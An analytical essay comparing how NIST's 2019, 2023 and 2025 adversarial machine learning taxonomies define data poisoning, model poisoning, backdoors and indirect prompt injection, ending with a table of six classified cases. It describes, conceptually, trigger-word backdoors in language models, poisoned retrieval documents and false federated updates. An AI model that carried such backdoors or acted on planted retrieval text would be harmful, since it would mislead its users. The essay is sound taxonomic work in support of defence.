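### Where the unsupervised attacks are

The 2025 edition describes data poisoning attacks as "applicable to all learning paradigms", and it lists supervised, unsupervised, semi-supervised, reinforcement, federated and ensemble learning. By this account, unlabelled data can be poisoned, but the edition gives little detail about how.

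Its main examples of unsupervised poisoning, attacks on centroid anomaly detectors and on malware clustering, appear in one sentence of the section on availability. The section on backdoors includes a defence for the network-traffic detector that Rubinstein and colleagues attacked with chaff, although that attack used no trigger. Carlini's attack on semi-supervised learning appears under targeted poisoning.

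NIST puts the centroid attack under availability, but Kloft and Laskov classified it as an attack on integrity, because the attacker wants the detector to accept something it should reject. The attack also fits NIST's own definition of an integrity violation, which requires that the system produce predictions that suit the adversary. The same is true of another example in the availability section, in which an attacker imitates faulty sensor signals while an industrial plant's detector is retraining, so that the detector later misses real attacks.

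NIST's choice still has some merit. In the earlier example, a detector that accepted delivery times from 5 to 15 minutes ended up accepting times from 10 to 20. It then missed the attacker's 20-minute report, which is a failure of integrity. It also raised false alarms about honest deliveries that took less than 10 minutes, and enough false alarms could make the owner stop using it, which would be a failure of availability. The attack therefore affects both properties, and which one to put first depends on the attacker's purpose.

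Poisoning attacks on clustering fit the 2025 definition of availability less well than the 2023 one. In the 2023 edition, an availability attack tries to break down a model's performance, which describes the effect of a bridge point reasonably well. The 2025 edition refers to users' "timely and reliable access" to a system's services. An analyst whose malware clusters have merged still receives a result on time. Whether that counts as reliable access depends on whether "reliable" describes the access or the result.

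The 2019 draft had a glossary entry for obfuscation attacks, which hide samples in an existing cluster, but the 2023 and 2025 glossaries omit it. An obfuscation attack still meets the definition of data poisoning, but none of the narrower categories was designed for it. Targeted poisoning is the closest, because the attacker cares about a few chosen samples, though NIST defines it as changing a model's predictions, and clustering does not produce predictions.

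In reinforcement learning, it is not always obvious what the training data are. A robot that learns to park by trial and error, for instance, has no fixed file of examples. The 2019 draft describes its training data as sequences of actions, observations and rewards. By this description, an attacker who changes the reward for a bad parking attempt from 0 to 1 has poisoned the data. If the attacker instead moves the lines on the parking bay, the robot still records its observations and rewards accurately, but the attacker has influenced them. The 2025 definition leaves it unclear whether the attacker has then controlled the data or only the robot's surroundings.

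### Source code and finished models

According to the 2025 edition, an attacker can plant a backdoor by changing source code, especially when a customer pays someone else to train a model. "Backdoor poisoning" is therefore not always data poisoning, even though the edition also gives it as an example of what an attacker can do by controlling the training data.

The glossary is less clear about whether an attack through code is model poisoning. Its entry for "poisoning attacks" describes model poisoning as modifying the training process itself, which would include altering the loss function. But its entry for "model poisoning" requires "model control", which the glossary defines as control of the model's parameters and treats as separate from control of source code. An attacker who changes only the loss function therefore meets the first description but not the second.

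An example in the main text supports the wider reading. Many neural networks train with dropout, which switches off random parts of the network at each step. In the "Dropout Attack", an adversary manipulates this randomness to make the model less accurate on certain classes. Vassilev and colleagues discuss the attack under model poisoning, although the attacker needs neither false examples nor direct control of the parameters.

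They also describe model poisoning as an attempt to modify the "trained" model directly. Altering a spam filter's weights after training ends but before release would fit this description but not the glossary's definition of a poisoning attack, which requires interference during training. The simplest solution is to count any hostile change to the model before deployment as poisoning, but the edition doesn't define it that way.

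### Generative AI and the supply chain

For generative AI, the 2025 edition discusses data poisoning and model poisoning together in a section on supply chains. Developers of large models depend on data from outside sources, much as programmers depend on other people's software. The edition cites an estimate that a model with 520 billion parameters might need 11 trillion tokens of training text, which is too much for anyone to check by hand. The index, however, lists only model poisoning under supply-chain attacks.

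In this section, data poisoning covers pretraining, instruction tuning and training on human preferences, so it includes both a poisoned web page and a dishonest worker who picks the worse of two answers. The section also mentions attackers who buy expired domains listed in a dataset.

The edition uses "targeted poisoning" differently here than in its glossary, where a targeted attack changes the result for a small number of chosen samples. One of the section's examples is a language model that gives bad summaries whenever a request contains a particular trigger word. Any number of requests could contain that word, so the example better fits the glossary's definition of a backdoor, which is behaviour that follows a particular pattern in the input.

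The two editions also differ in how much they cover ordinary software attacks. The 2023 edition has a section on deserialization vulnerabilities, which arise when a computer runs hidden code while rebuilding a saved model from a file. The 2025 edition has no such section and covers only attacks that exploit the "statistical and data-based properties" of machine learning. Under this rule, a model file that installs password-stealing software would be an ordinary software attack.

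### False documents

The 2025 edition classifies attacks on retrieval databases as indirect prompt injection. That label fits poorly when the planted text contains no instructions, as with false opening hours for a shop. A change in NIST's glossary makes this classification easier to defend.

In the 2023 glossary, Vassilev and colleagues describe indirect prompt injection as an attempt to inject instructions through something the model reads, such as a web page. A page with a false timetable would not qualify, because it contains no instructions. The 2025 glossary no longer mentions instructions and defines prompt injection as an attack that exploits the combining of untrusted input with a prompt written by someone more trusted, such as the application's designer. The page can count as indirect prompt injection under this definition, because the attacker takes advantage of the system adding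 the false timetable to the designer's prompt.

The main text's general description of indirect prompt injection, however, still refers to injecting "system prompts". The glossary's entry on retrieval is also confusing. It says that retrieval lets people modify a model's "internal knowledge" without retraining, which, taken literally, would mean that a false document changes the model. Other parts of the entry make clear that retrieval only adds outside text to the model's input.

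MITRE, the research organisation whose staff helped write the 2019 draft, lists the same case in its catalogue as "RAG Poisoning". MITRE therefore classes the false timetable as poisoning, while NIST classes it as indirect prompt injection.

### Stricter definitions than examples

One of NIST's examples of a real poisoning attack, the case of Microsoft's chatbot Tay, may not meet NIST's own definition. Vassilev and colleagues call the Tay incident the first real-world poisoning attack and write that Tay updated in real time from its conversations, but it is unclear from public evidence how much Tay learned from them.

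Their account of the VirusTotal case also differs from AVID's. They write that someone submitted similar ransomware samples so that the ransomware family would be misclassified, whereas AVID reports that the variants, some of which did not run, were classified the same way as the original. Both accounts could be true if a file that does not run should not count as ransomware. Neither account shows that a model was trained on the files.

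The attacks on Gmail's spam filter fit the definition better. Vassilev and colleagues explain that in all three cases the attackers relied on systems that kept learning after release. They conclude that such attacks are difficult in practice because they require control over the training process. That conclusion is too strong for data poisoning, which by their own definition requires control only of data. Elsewhere in the edition, they note that an attacker with little money could control a fraction of a public dataset.

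### What NIST leaves to others

All the editions exclude accidents, so an annotator who mislabels a picture by mistake is not a poisoner under any of them. The 2019 draft lists design flaws and biased data as problems that are not attacks. The 2023 edition excludes such flaws even if an adversary could exploit them. The 2025 edition excludes design and implementation flaws that cause failures without an adversary.

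The 2023 and 2025 editions also leave attacks on the computers and networks that run AI systems to traditional cybersecurity taxonomies. This excludes DNS cache poisoning on its own, but not data poisoning by conventional means, such as using a stolen password to relabel a dataset.

Vassilev and colleagues describe their terminology as a starting point and don't claim to cover everything. They counted more than 11,000 papers on attacks against machine learning between 2021 and July 2024. The report is voluntary guidance with no legal force. A contract that requires protection against "data poisoning as defined by NIST" would need to name the edition and specify whether the glossary's definition or identifier .013 applies. Otherwise a supplier could argue that it only had to prevent attacks on availability.

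### Six cases compared

The table applies the definitions in three of the NIST documents to six cases. It leaves out the March 2023 draft, which the January 2024 edition replaced. In the third case, a participant in federated learning sends a false update without altering any training data. The retrieved page contains false facts but no instructions, and the attacker who forges the DNS record only wants to steal passwords.

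| Case | 2019 draft | 2023 edition | 2025 edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| An attacker flips a label | Poisoning (label manipulation) | Data poisoning | Data poisoning |
| An attacker adds a bridge point between clusters | Poisoning in the main text, undecided in the glossary | Data poisoning | Data poisoning, listed under availability |
| A participant sends a false federated update | Poisoning, but the type is undecided | Model poisoning | Model poisoning |
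| An attacker plants a false page in a retrieval database | Not poisoning | Not data poisoning; undecided whether it is prompt injection | Indirect prompt injection |
| A clerk mislabels an example by accident | Not an attack | Not an attack | Not an attack |
| An attacker forges a DNS record | Outside its subject | Left to other taxonomies | Left to other taxonomies |

Poisoning in the 2019 draft includes altering the model, but the only direct method the draft lists is tampering with the algorithm. The false update is therefore hard to classify, because a participant can send one while the server's algorithm works as intended.

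Under the 2019 draft, the false page is clearly not poisoning, but only because poisoning must change the model or its training data, and the page changes neither. The draft has no category for attacks on retrieval databases, which is unsurprising, since the paper that introduced retrieval-augmented generation appeared a year later.

Two of these answers would change if a model were later trained on the false page, or on pictures that a researcher downloaded from the attacker's server because of the forged DNS record. The 2023 and 2025 editions would then count either attack as data poisoning. The 2019 draft would call the attack on the pictures indirect poisoning, because the attacker reached them before the researcher prepared them for training.
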